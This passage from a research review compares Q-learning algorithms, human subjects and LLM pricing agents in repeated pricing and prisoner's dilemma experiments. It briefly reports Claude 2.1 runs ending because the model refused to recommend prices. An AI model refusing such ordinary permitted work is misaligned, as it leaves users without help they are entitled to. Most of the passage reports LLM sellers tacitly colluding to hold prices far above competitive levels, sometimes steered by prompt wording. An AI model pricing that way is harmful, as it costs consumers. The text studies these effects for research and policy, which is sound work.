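|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Three people | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 |

With two firms, the Q-learners had a price index of 0.99, compared with 0.61 for people in their third game. Punishment helped keep the Q-learners' prices high, since in 81 per cent of the two-firm simulations they had learned strategies that made undercutting unprofitable. With three firms, they had learned such strategies in 63 per cent of simulations, and they charged more than people only in the first two games.

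A third firm makes undercutting more tempting. When two firms both charge 4, each earns 120, and a firm that cuts to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180. With three firms, the cut still earns 180, but staying at 4 earns only 80. People face the same temptation, yet in their third game the extra firm lowered their average price by only 0.44, compared with 1.72 for the Q-learners. A third firm also enlarges the Q-tables, from 216 entries to 1,296. Across all 10,000 settings, 53 per cent of strategies in three-firm markets amounted to charging the Nash price whatever happened, compared with almost none in two-firm markets.

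Experience closed the remaining gap between people and Q-learners in three-firm markets. People improved from one game to the next, while the Q-learners had finished learning before the comparison began. When Werner gave other participants six games instead of three, two Q-learners still charged more than two people, but three Q-learners did not charge significantly more than three people after the second game. An algorithm's advantage over beginners may matter little to firms whose managers have set prices for years. However, the main result for three people comes from only seven independent groups, too few to detect a modest difference.

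### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people and Q-learners in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and mostly found the opposite of the two-firm result. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50, and the cooperator earns 12. If both defect, each earns 25. If both cooperate, each earns a reward of 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff in that round by 13 if the other defects, and by 50 minus the reward if the other cooperates. With a reward of 40 or 48, but not 32, a player gives up less by cooperating when the other cooperates too, so the game has strategic complementarities.

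Kasberger and colleagues combined the three rewards with four discount factors. For people, the discount factor was the chance of another round. They took the human data for eight of the twelve combinations from earlier experiments and ran new sessions with 240 participants for the other four. The Q-learners had the same memory, learning rate and amount of exploration as in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, with people first and Q-learners second.

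| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve cases, and the difference was significant in eight. The gap was widest at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and Q-learners almost never did.

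One measure of how risky it is to cooperate compares grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever, with always defecting. In the case with the widest gap, two grim-trigger players each earn a discounted total of 160, and a player who always defects against grim trigger earns 125. Against a player who always defects, grim trigger earns 87 and always defecting earns 100. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other player also uses it exceeds 13/48, about 27 per cent. This threshold is 81 per cent at a reward of 32, and 3 per cent in the easiest game, which has a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95.

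Both Q-learners and people cooperate less as this threshold rises. Risk in this sense doesn't fully explain the gap between them, however, because cooperation is already risk-dominant at 27 per cent. Kasberger and colleagues point to differences in how the two learn. People can infer what a partner intends, and they come to the laboratory with a lifetime of practice in cooperating, while a Q-learner starts with no experience.

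The payoffs may explain why starting from scratch is such a handicap. Early in training, both Q-learners choose mostly at random. When mutual cooperation earns 40, cooperating against a random opponent earns an average of 26 a round and defecting earns 37.5. Each Q-learner therefore learns to defect first. After that, a random attempt at cooperation usually earns 12 instead of 25. The attempt is worthwhile only if the other player soon cooperates too and future rounds carry enough weight to make up for the loss. A person may cooperate in the first round hoping the other player will too, but a Q-learner settles on cooperation only after it has proved worthwhile.

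People and Q-learners also cooperate in different ways. With a discount factor of at least 0.90 and a reward of at least 40, between 83 and 95 per cent of people used grim trigger, tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) or variants of these. Q-learners that cooperated mainly used win-stay lose-shift and win-shift lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise, so two players who use it return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. Win-shift lose-shift cooperates only if both players have just defected, so two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

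At a reward of 48, win-shift lose-shift was the most common strategy among patient Q-learners. Its share rose from 56 to 64 per cent as the discount factor went from 0.90 to 0.95, which is why their cooperation rate fell. The strategy is a mistake because a player could gain by defecting in the cooperative rounds, though only 2 every other round. Kasberger and colleagues trace it to a process that begins when both players happen to try cooperation after a run of mutual defection, much like the coupling Banchio and Mantegazza describe.

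In the main comparison, each Q-learner trained with a single partner, while people changed partners between games. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated Q-learners within groups of ten, as they had done with people, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Fixed partners therefore probably made the Q-learners more cooperative than they would have been under the human procedure, although larger groups also need longer training, which may explain some of the change.

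### Why the two results differ

The two-firm market in Werner's study resembles the easiest of these dilemmas. Its discount factor is 0.95. A seller who charges 4 against a rival that always charges 1 loses only 30 in a single round, then drops to 1. Successful collusion earns the seller an extra 90 every round. By the grim-trigger calculation, colluding is worthwhile even if the chance of a cooperative rival is as low as 2 per cent.

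The Q-learners in that market also explored far more. With Werner's two-firm settings, after 100 million rounds a seller would still choose at random 37 per cent of the time. Kasberger and colleagues tested the effect of exploration by increasing the random visits to each table entry from about 20 to 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48, Q-learners then cooperated slightly but significantly more than people. In most other games they cooperated less than before. At a discount factor of 0.90 and a reward of 40, for example, their cooperation fell from 39 to about 20 per cent. More exploration therefore increases cooperation when it is easy to sustain, as in Werner's two-firm market, but tends to reduce it otherwise.

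People had a harder task in the pricing game than in the prisoner's dilemma. They had to settle on one of six prices instead of one of two actions, and they had only three games to learn, while the new prisoner's dilemma sessions allowed up to fifteen. The studies also chose their algorithms differently. Werner picked the best of 10,000 settings, as a firm might before using an algorithm, while the main results of Kasberger and colleagues come from standard settings not tuned to the game.

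### One algorithm among people

Many real markets have both kinds of seller. In Werner's mixed markets, people competed against the top-scoring strategy, which did no further learning. It was a form of win-stay lose-shift: charge 4 if all firms charged 4 in the last round, or if all charged 1, and otherwise charge 1. A participant who set no prices received the algorithm's profits, so undercutting it took money from a real person. The average prices over all three games were:

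| Number of algorithms | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

In a two-firm market, replacing one person with the algorithm made no significant difference. Werner estimates that by the third game 61 per cent of people always cooperated with the algorithm, while 29 per cent exploited it in a cycle. The exploiters charged 3 when it was about to charge 4, then charged 1 for a round so that it would return to 4. Against one algorithm, the cycle earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, compared with 120 from steady cooperation. Against two algorithms, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, compared with 80 from cooperating. The share of people who exploited two algorithms was still 29 per cent, though, and 48 per cent cooperated with them.

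Prices were lowest in markets with one algorithm and two people. The algorithm goes back to charging 4 only after all three firms have charged 1 in the same round, so both people have to work out the same plan and follow it without talking. Most pairs failed, and prices stayed close to 1. The drop from the all-human price is only weakly significant (p = 0.07).

An earlier experiment with 309 participants, reported in Normann and Sternberg's *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2021), suggested the opposite. It also used three firms, but only two prices, high and low. Normann and Sternberg wrote the algorithm themselves, as a version of tit-for-tat that starts with the high price and then charges it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that charged it in the last round. In the third game, when participants did not know whether an algorithm was present, firms chose the high price 51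 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 22 per cent without it. When participants knew, the figures were 38 and 28 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Telling participants whether an algorithm was present had no significant effect on prices.

This rule's leniency probably explains much of the difference from Werner's result. If only one rival charges the high price, the rule also charges it half the time, whereas Werner's algorithm charges 1 when only one firm charges 4. But leniency also puts the firm using the rule at a disadvantage. Normann and Sternberg found that all firms earned more when an algorithm was present, but the firm that used it earned significantly less than its rivals, so each firm would rather have a competitor adopt it.

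### Letting people choose the algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let some participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. They reused Werner's two-firm market and algorithm, and divided 300 participants equally into three groups. The first group set its own prices. In the second, each participant could hand all pricing to the algorithm for a whole game. In the third, participants could take the algorithm's advice and override it in any round. Everyone first practised against the algorithm, and the two groups that could use it also saw how profitable it had been in the earlier study. Each participant then played five games.

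| Group | Average price, first game | Average price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Advice | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the fifth game, prices were significantly lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. The result is stronger for advice, because those prices were lower from the start. Under full delegation the reversal took time, and the average price over all five games did not differ significantly from the price without an algorithm.

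When both firms delegated, they always charged 4 and earned 120 each. But after the first game, both firms delegated in only about a quarter of markets, and only one did in about half. Delegating still earned more on average than manual pricing, at 120 a round compared with 95 when the rival had delegated, and 57 compared with 50 when it had not.

Some firms that delegated earned far less than these averages. In 35 per cent of the mixed markets, the person who had kept control used the cycle of undercutting and resetting. The firm that had delegated then earned 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, and Normann and colleagues argue that this put people off delegating again. The person undercutting also earned less than they could have, since the cycle earns 105 a round and cooperation earns 120. Participants had practised and had seen the profit figures, so Normann and colleagues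 interpret the undercutting as a wish to outperform the other player. Some participants may also have miscalculated, because the two strategies differ by only 15 a round.

Markets in which neither firm delegated had lower prices than markets in the group without an algorithm, although both played the same game. People who refuse to delegate may be more competitive to begin with. Many of them also started by testing whether their rival had delegated, which can spoil cooperation from the first round.

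Participants took advice more often than they delegated, with average adoption rates of about 82 and 53 per cent. Even when both firms took advice, the average price was only about 2.5, because participants often overrode the advice. After a price cut, the algorithm recommends a price of 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round. In roughly a third or more of the cases where it recommended 1, participants charged more, which led the algorithm to recommend 1 again. Two copies of the algorithm would finish this punishment in one round. When only one firm had taken advice, it lasted three rounds on average, and in one market the first punishment lasted 21. People without the algorithm had no such punishment to complete, and by the fifth game they typically started at a price of about 3 and stayed there.

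## Language models as sellers

A Q-learner starts with uninformed estimates and needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to improve them. A language model also starts with no experience of the particular market, but it was trained on a great deal of text about prices and competitors. Pairs of LLM sellers often charge well above the Nash price within 300 rounds, though this depends heavily on the prompt's wording and the information it includes about past prices.

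### GPT-4 alone and against a copy

Fish and colleagues first posted their experiments in 2024 and have since extended them, most recently in August 2026. They replaced the Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm logit market with LLM agents. In this market, the Nash price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93.

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as monopolists, since they reasoned that a model that cannot price well alone is of little use in a market with a rival. Each model had three runs of 300 periods. GPT-4 found the monopoly price within 100 periods in all three runs, and from then on it captured 99 per cent of the possible profit in 96 per cent of periods. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never found it, and two of Claude 2.1's runs ended early because the model refused to recommend prices. GPT-4's performance also depended on the notes that the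 agent writes to itself. It reached the monopoly price in all 12 further runs with its notes, but in only 6 out of 12 when they erased the notes after every period, although the prompt still included the table of past prices and profits.

Fish and colleagues then matched GPT-4 sellers against each other, in 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts open with an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The first, called the profit prompt here, adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, permits risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

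Prices rose above the Nash level under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods (a price index of 0.48), and the profit index was 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were significantly higher and profits were close to the joint-monopoly level, even though some sellers charged more than a monopolist would.

### How much the wording matters

The sentence about selling more at a lower price gave GPT-4 no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies of the agent whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, all 20 copies with each prompt answered yes. The wording therefore changed which considerations the agents acted on. It had a similar effect in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Agents kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower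 payments, and 0.6 per cent when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again produced significantly higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower overall than in the original experiment. Under the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, though only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price. This changes the original conclusion, because with this model one sentence in the prompt determines whether prices are supracompetitive at all.

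Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after their main experiment. The average price was 1.79 (a price index of 0.70) and the median was 1.72 (an index of 0.55), but the profit index was only 0.43. Two sellers steadily charging 1.79 would have a profit index of about 0.9, so prices must have varied considerably between runs, sellers or periods, and some were probably too high to be profitable. The more capable model still priced above the Nash level, but it was no better than GPT-4 at achieving the joint monopoly outcome.

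Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, varied the model's training as well as the prompt. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on solved examples of simple economic games, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to consider also what would happen if everyone acted as it did. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, all three models priced above the Nash price. The ordinary GPT-4o priced near the monopoly level, the self-interested version lower and the moral version lowest. With a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the Nash price, the moral version charged well below it, and the ordinary model charged somewhat above it. The ordinary model's prices changed most with the prompt's wording. The moral version's low prices are surprising, because a seller that considered what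 would happen if both sellers acted alike should choose the monopoly price. Perhaps the training also gave it some concern for customers.

*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports prices above the competitive level in a two-firm pricing game, with outcomes that differed between English and Portuguese prompts. Results like these fit the theoretical model in *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), in which two sellers rely on the same pre-trained LLM and one parameter represents the LLM's internal bias towards high prices. If such a bias exists, both sellers can start with high prices without having learned anything about each other.

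### Is it fear of a price war?

To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of those 221 came from sellers with the profit prompt. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sentences are rare and a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices.

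They therefore ran an experiment that is impossible with people. They returned each finished run to one of its early periods, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and had the model choose that period's price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the new price was higher than the original by 0.039 on average. The increase was 0.058 for sellers with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 for those with the profit prompt, as one would expect if sellers with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both versions of the experiment erased the same notes, so the erasure cannot account for the difference between them.

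The experiment shows that plans affect prices. It is weaker evidence of how much of the high price comes from fear, because an agent that follows its own notes would respond to almost any implanted plan. Sellers with the undercutting prompt ended up 0.22 above the Nash price, and the effect of the implanted plans is modest compared with that gap.

As a second piece of evidence, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 0.20 by the rival was followed by a cut of about 0.02 in the next period, and with the undercutting prompt the response was even smaller. They interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment, but strategic complementarity alone would produce such a response. In this market, a seller's most profitable price in a single round falls by about 0.08 when the rival cuts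 by 0.20, so a seller that chose the best reply to the last price would react about four times as strongly as the language models did with the profit prompt. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues answered a cut of 0.20 with one of about 0.24. Ordinary price movements are a poor guide to what would follow a large deviation, so forced price cuts are a better test.

A third result casts some doubt on the idea that the agents weigh a quick gain against later losses. In 12 runs, Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Less patient Q-learners charge less, but the language models' average price was 1.685, practically the same as without the addition. The instruction gives no discount rate, though, so a seller could follow it by preferring early profit only slightly. The plans also became 1.7 times as likely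 to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

The evidence as a whole supports the claim that concern about price wars is a contributing cause, but it does not show that these sellers have developed a punishment strategy that would make undercutting unprofitable.

### Hours instead of years

If sellers changed prices every five minutes, a 300-period run with LLM sellers would last 25 hours, while the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues would need about eight years to settle. After 300 periods, those Q-learners would still choose prices at random more than 99 per cent of the time.

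The speed at which LLM sellers reach high prices removes the most practical objection to algorithmic collusion, that no firm would wait as long for profits as Q-learning requires. Fish and colleagues attribute this speed to pre-training, which the model's developer has already paid for. The run lengths are not fully comparable, because Calvano and colleagues stopped a run only when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, while Fish and colleagues stopped at 300 rounds regardless. Fish and colleagues' results therefore show how quickly LLM sellers reach high prices, but not how long those prices would last. Each LLM decision also costs far more than one update of a Q-table, which gives firms a reason to consult the model less often.

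### A benchmark without language models

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a firm connects a model to its market changes the result. Competition is harsher in their main market than in the logit market, because the two firms sell identical products and the cheaper firm serves all the buyers. If their prices are equal, they split the buyers equally. Each unit costs the firms 0.10, and there are 1,000 buyers who will pay up to 0.36. The firms choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart.

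If both firms charge 0.126, two steps above cost, each earns 13, and a firm that undercuts by one step also earns 13. At three steps above cost, each earns 19.5 but could earn 26 by undercutting. The symmetric equilibria of the one-shot game are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. The joint-monopoly price is 0.36, at which each firm earns 130. In this market, Bichler and colleagues set the price index to 0 at cost and 1 at 0.36.

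In the same setting, seven standard learning methods (Q-learning was not one of them) competed in all 28 possible pairs, counting each method against itself, for ten million periods. Prices ended in the equilibrium range in 25 of the 28 pairings. One of these was PPO against itself. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that maximises cumulative reward, so taking future profit into account was not enough to produce high prices.

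The clearest exception was UCB, the method that favours actions it has tried less often. Two UCB sellers ended with a price index of 0.93, even though either could have gained greatly by undercutting. A likely explanation is that UCB makes no random choices. Two copies that try the same prices in the same periods always tie, so each finds that the highest price earns the most and gets no data on what undercutting would earn. Punishment cannot be the reason, because UCB keeps no record of a rival's prices.

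Methods that observe only the profit from the price they chose, such as UCB, learned slowly. Prices settled within 10,000 periods when both sellers used their rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned, but took a median of about 600,000 periods when neither did.

### Posting a price or issuing a distribution

Bichler and colleagues then built LLM sellers in several formats, most of them with Gemini 3 Flash. Two formats are at the centre of their paper:

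| | Price-posting agent | Distribution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One price | A probability for each of the 21 prices |
| Frequency | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| History in the prompt | The last 100 periods, one entry per period | The last 75 periods, one line of statistics per price |
| Rival's past prices | Visible | Hidden |
| Instruction | The profit prompt | A neutral request to price well |

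The price-posting agent closely follows the design of Fish and colleagues. The distribution agent is cheaper to run because, between consultations with the model, software draws each period's price from the model's latest distribution.

In self-play, price-posting agents charged an average of 0.32 in the last third of their 300 periods, which left consumers 15 per cent of the available surplus. Distribution agents charged 0.113 at the end of 2,000 periods, which left consumers 95 per cent. A variant that issues a distribution every 50 periods also ended at 0.113, even though it was given the profit prompt. The format of the agent can therefore outweigh the large effect of prompt wording that Fish and colleagues found.

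Bichler and colleagues picked the 25-period agent from a set of candidates partly because it came close to equilibrium play in earlier self-play tests, so its low prices were to be expected. The 50-period agent is stronger evidence because they picked it for high profits and prices, though only after discarding the candidates that did worst on any measure of learning.

### Why one format competes

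When the cheapest seller takes the whole market, choosing prices at random pushes prices down. Suppose two distribution agents each put half their probability on 0.36 and half on 0.347. A seller that charges 0.36 makes a sale only if the other also charges 0.36, so it earns 65 on average. A seller that charges 0.347 either has the market to itself or shares it, and earns about 185 on average. The next summary will show that the lower price earned nearly three times as much, and both agents will shift probability towards it. The same shift then happens at the next lower price. The summary does not link one seller's earlier price to the other's later reaction.

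Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that imitates these agents. It keeps a little over half of its previous distribution, favours recently profitable prices, and tries a few prices slightly above its current range but avoids those well above it. When it replaced the LLM in 70 simulated games, its final price was within 0.020 of the LLM's on average, closer than other simple rules such as raising the price after a sale and lowering it after none. This suggests that the distribution agents search for profitable prices without reasoning much about their rival.

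The two formats differ in several ways at once, so Bichler and colleagues also changed the price-posting agent piece by piece. They did this in the logit market, with five runs for each version:

| Change to the price-posting agent | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Issues a distribution instead of one price | 1.07 |
| Chooses from a price grid and sees only five past periods | 1.13 |
| Does not see the rival's prices | 0.56 |
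| Sees a summary instead of the period-by-period history | 0.53 |
| Sees a summary without the rival's prices | 0.31 |
| The same, and issues a distribution | 0.24 |
| The same, with each distribution lasting 50 periods | 0.14 |

The information the agent sees affects prices here far more than the form of its answer does. Prices stay high even with a short history, as long as it lists both sellers' prices in order. Hiding the rival's prices had an inconsistent effect, with the index ranging from about 0.25 to 0.93 across the five runs. Summarising the history lowered the index in every run.

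These results fit the punishment account, since an agent can hardly be deterred by retaliation it cannot detect. They fit equally well a simpler account, in which sellers match the high prices they see. The finding that the form of the answer hardly matters comes only from the logit market, where a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals loses only a few customers. Where it would lose all of them, as in the example above, random prices should push market prices down more.

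The agents' notes changed with the information they were given. Bichler and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about the rival's behaviour, such as retaliation, price wars or resetting the price. At least one appeared in 94 per cent of the notes by price-posting agents and 34 per cent of those by distribution agents. In the piecemeal tests, the share fell from 98 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent when the agent saw only a summary without the rival's prices. The talk of price wars in Fish and colleagues' study may therefore come as much from the table of past prices in the prompt as from the model itself.

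### Setting a high price, then undercutting it

Price-posting agents do not always hold a high price steadily. Bichler and colleagues describe a recurring pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. One seller raises its price to the ceiling of 0.36 and leaves it there, while the other prices just below it and makes all or nearly all the sales. Later, the first seller briefly undercuts the second, collects the profit, and returns to the ceiling.

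The payoffs explain why a seller would hold a price at which nobody buys. A seller that undercuts at 0.347 earns 247 in that period, while two sellers that share the market at 0.113 earn 6.5 each. One good period earns as much as 38 periods of competition, so waiting at the ceiling can be profitable if the rival follows the seller up. Both sellers would do slightly better by tying at 0.36, where each earns 130 in every period, but only if neither cuts its price slightly to earn an extra 117.

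With three price-posting agents, the lowest price repeatedly fell towards the competitive range and then jumped back up. It averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. With four agents, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from period 74 all four charged the ceiling price and shared the market equally. Two agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it, and the price averaged 0.29. The pattern also appeared when the two sellers used different formats. Each case was run only once, so the difference between three and four agents may be due to chance.

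Frequent price cuts occur alongside prices far above cost, as in the cycles that Siegieda found among Q-learners. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" and do not claim that the cycles are equilibria, because they have not checked whether a seller could earn more by behaving differently.

### Does complementarity matter?

In the logit market, a seller's best price rises by about 0.4 for every increase of 1 in the rival's price. In the winner-takes-all market, the best price also rises with the rival's, as in Werner's market, but the incentive to charge more does not grow steadily. For example, suppose a seller raises its price from 0.295 to 0.308. If the rival charges 0.282, the seller's profit does not change, because it has no customers at either price. If the rival charges 0.295, the seller loses the customers it had when the prices were tied, and its profit falls by 97.5.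 The increase raises the seller's profit only if the rival charges 0.321 or more, and then by 13.

Undercutting is also more tempting in the winner-takes-all market. The best cut from the joint-monopoly price raises a seller's profit for one round by 90 per cent there, compared with about 22 per cent in the logit market. Even so, the price index of the price-posting agents was about 0.85 in the winner-takes-all market, compared with 0.97 in the logit market. Smooth complementarity may have helped a little, but these agents kept prices high without it.

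Quantity competition is a harder test of coordination, because when one firm produces less, its rival usually has more reason to expand. In the Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. In equilibrium, each of two firms produces 1/3, while joint profit is highest when each produces 1/4. If one firm cuts back from 1/3 to 1/4, the other's best reply rises from 1/3 to 3/8.

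*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested LLM agents in a market where each firm chose its output and an investment that lowers its unit cost. The agents saw past outcomes but not the formulas behind them. When LLM firms faced each other, they produced less than the equilibrium quantity, and prices reached up to twice the Nash level.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this is not a failure to optimise. The agents, especially those based on GPT-4, chose close to the best quantities when their opponent always played its equilibrium strategy or always gave the best reply to recent outcomes. Their investments, which affect only their own costs, were also closer to optimal than their output was. These results rule out general incompetence. The agents may still make mistakes that arise only between two learners, as the UCB sellers did, because an opponent with a fixed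 rule is easier to learn about than one that is also changing.

In markets with firms of different sizes, medium and large firms held back output, while small firms produced about their equilibrium quantity or more. Deshpande and Jacobson take this as a sign that the models have no built-in preference for low output. Substitution also predicts this pattern, since small firms gain by expanding when large ones hold back. However, in Deshpande and Jacobson's demand curve, price is proportional to total output raised to a negative power ε, so quantities are substitutes only for a firm whose market share is below 1/(1 − ε). This limit is two thirds when ε is −0.5 and one half when ε is −1, so a dominant firm could face complementarity even here.

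LLM firms may also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate a 2024 experiment in which LLM firms with lasting memory sold several products in repeated Cournot games. Without exchanging messages, the firms came to specialise in different products. Substitution may make this easier, because the more one firm sells of a product, the less the other gains from selling it.

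High prices among LLM sellers therefore do not depend on strategic complementarity. Researchers do not yet know whether complementarity makes prices higher, because the pricing and quantity experiments differ in their models, prompts, payoffs and measures. They could test this by having LLM sellers play the matched games that Potters and Suetens designed for people.

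## Markets with different kinds of seller

In most experiments with LLM sellers, every firm used a copy of the same agent. In practice, competing firms are more likely to buy agents from different vendors, set different goals and have different data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most such differences weaken collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) finds that mixing models can raise or lower the sellers' profits, depending on which models are in the market.

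### Why unequal sellers should find it harder

Keppo and colleagues begin with a textbook model of two sellers that use grim trigger, with the Nash price as the permanent punishment. A seller sticks to the collusive price only if its discount factor is at least

(D − C) / (D − N).

C is the seller's profit per round while both sellers collude, N is its Nash profit, and D is its profit in the round when it drops to the Nash price and its rival does not.

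In the linear example market from the first section, a collusive price of 0.80 gives C = 0.192 and N = 0.144. A seller that drops to 0.40 earns D = 0.240, so the threshold is 0.048/0.096, or 0.50. The earlier figure of 57 per cent was higher because it let the seller make the most profitable cut, to 0.53. Sellers need less patience to sustain a lower collusive price. At 0.60, the threshold is 0.25.

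Both sellers have to pass this test, so the highest price they can sustain depends on the less patient one. If one seller has a discount factor of 0.30, the pair cannot sustain a price of 0.80 however patient the other is, though it could still sustain 0.60. If one seller has a discount factor of zero, the pair cannot sustain any price above the Nash price.

Unequal data matters because a seller can punish only the cuts it detects. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

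(D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

At a collusive price of 0.80, this simplifies to 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold is 0.50 if the rival always notices, 0.80 if it notices a quarter of the time, and 1 if it never does. The seller with good data has more reason to cheat, because its poorly informed rival may not catch it. But very patient sellers need little monitoring. With a discount factor of 0.95, a detection probability of just over 5 per cent is enough in this example.

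### Unequal patience and data in practice

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the two-firm logit market of Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Their sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. Each prompt contained the seller's cost, discount factor, last pricing plan and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or at round 1,000. They ran each combination of sellers ten times.

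| Sellers | Average price | Rise over the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs (discount factor 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic LLMs (discount factor 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |

Both differences lowered prices, as the model predicts. However, the model also predicts that a pair with one myopic seller will charge the Nash price, so it cannot explain the remaining 10 per cent.

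Strategic complementarity offers an explanation that doesn't involve punishment. A myopic seller's best price rises with its rival's, so a patient rival can raise it by keeping its own price high. Under the demand formula, a seller earns the most by charging about 1.64 if its rival always chooses the price that maximises its profit in the current round. The rival then charges about 1.55, and the average price is 8 per cent above the Nash price. Both sellers earn more than the Nash profit of 0.223, but the myopic follower earns 0.295 and the patient leader only 0.237. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller averaged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The patient seller's average is very close to the leader's best price, but one run is weak evidence of price leadership.

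In the detailed run with unequal data, the seller that could not see rival prices chose 1.60 in round 2 and settled there. The better-informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, close to its most profitable one-round reply of 1.53. This matches the prediction that the informed seller undercuts when nobody punishes it. Demand in this market has no random element, so if the less-informed seller's sales fell while its price stayed the same, its rival must have cut its price. That seller could have inferred this from its own sales figures but apparently did not.

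Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, in five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, a patient and a myopic seller charged 2.00, and two sellers with unequal data charged 2.09. They take the lower prices of the unequal pairs as confirmation of their main results, but all three prices are above the monopoly price. Two sellers that steadily charged 2.31 would have a profit index of only about 0.14, because so many customers would leave. At 2.00 the index would be about 0.96. Unequal patience therefore lowered the price but probably brought the sellers closer to the monopoly profit. Two myopic GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, which is barely above cost and much less than a seller that cares only about current profit should charge.

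### A language model against a Q-learner

Keppo and colleagues also trained pairs of Q-learners and matched one from each pair with an LLM seller. The Q-learner was either frozen, so that it followed its finished Q-table without updating it, or adaptive, so that it kept learning. No run met the stopping rule within 1,000 rounds. Prices were 2 per cent above the Nash price with the frozen Q-learner and 8 per cent above it with the adaptive one. These figures use the lower of the two sellers' prices in round 1,000, so they somewhat understate the price level compared with the averages in the table.

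Keppo and colleagues argue that the LLM tries to signal cooperation by keeping its price steady and that a Q-learner cannot interpret the signal. In one run, the LLM wrote that it was keeping its price at 1.59 to "foster cooperation", but it later lowered it to 1.51 to match the Q-learner.

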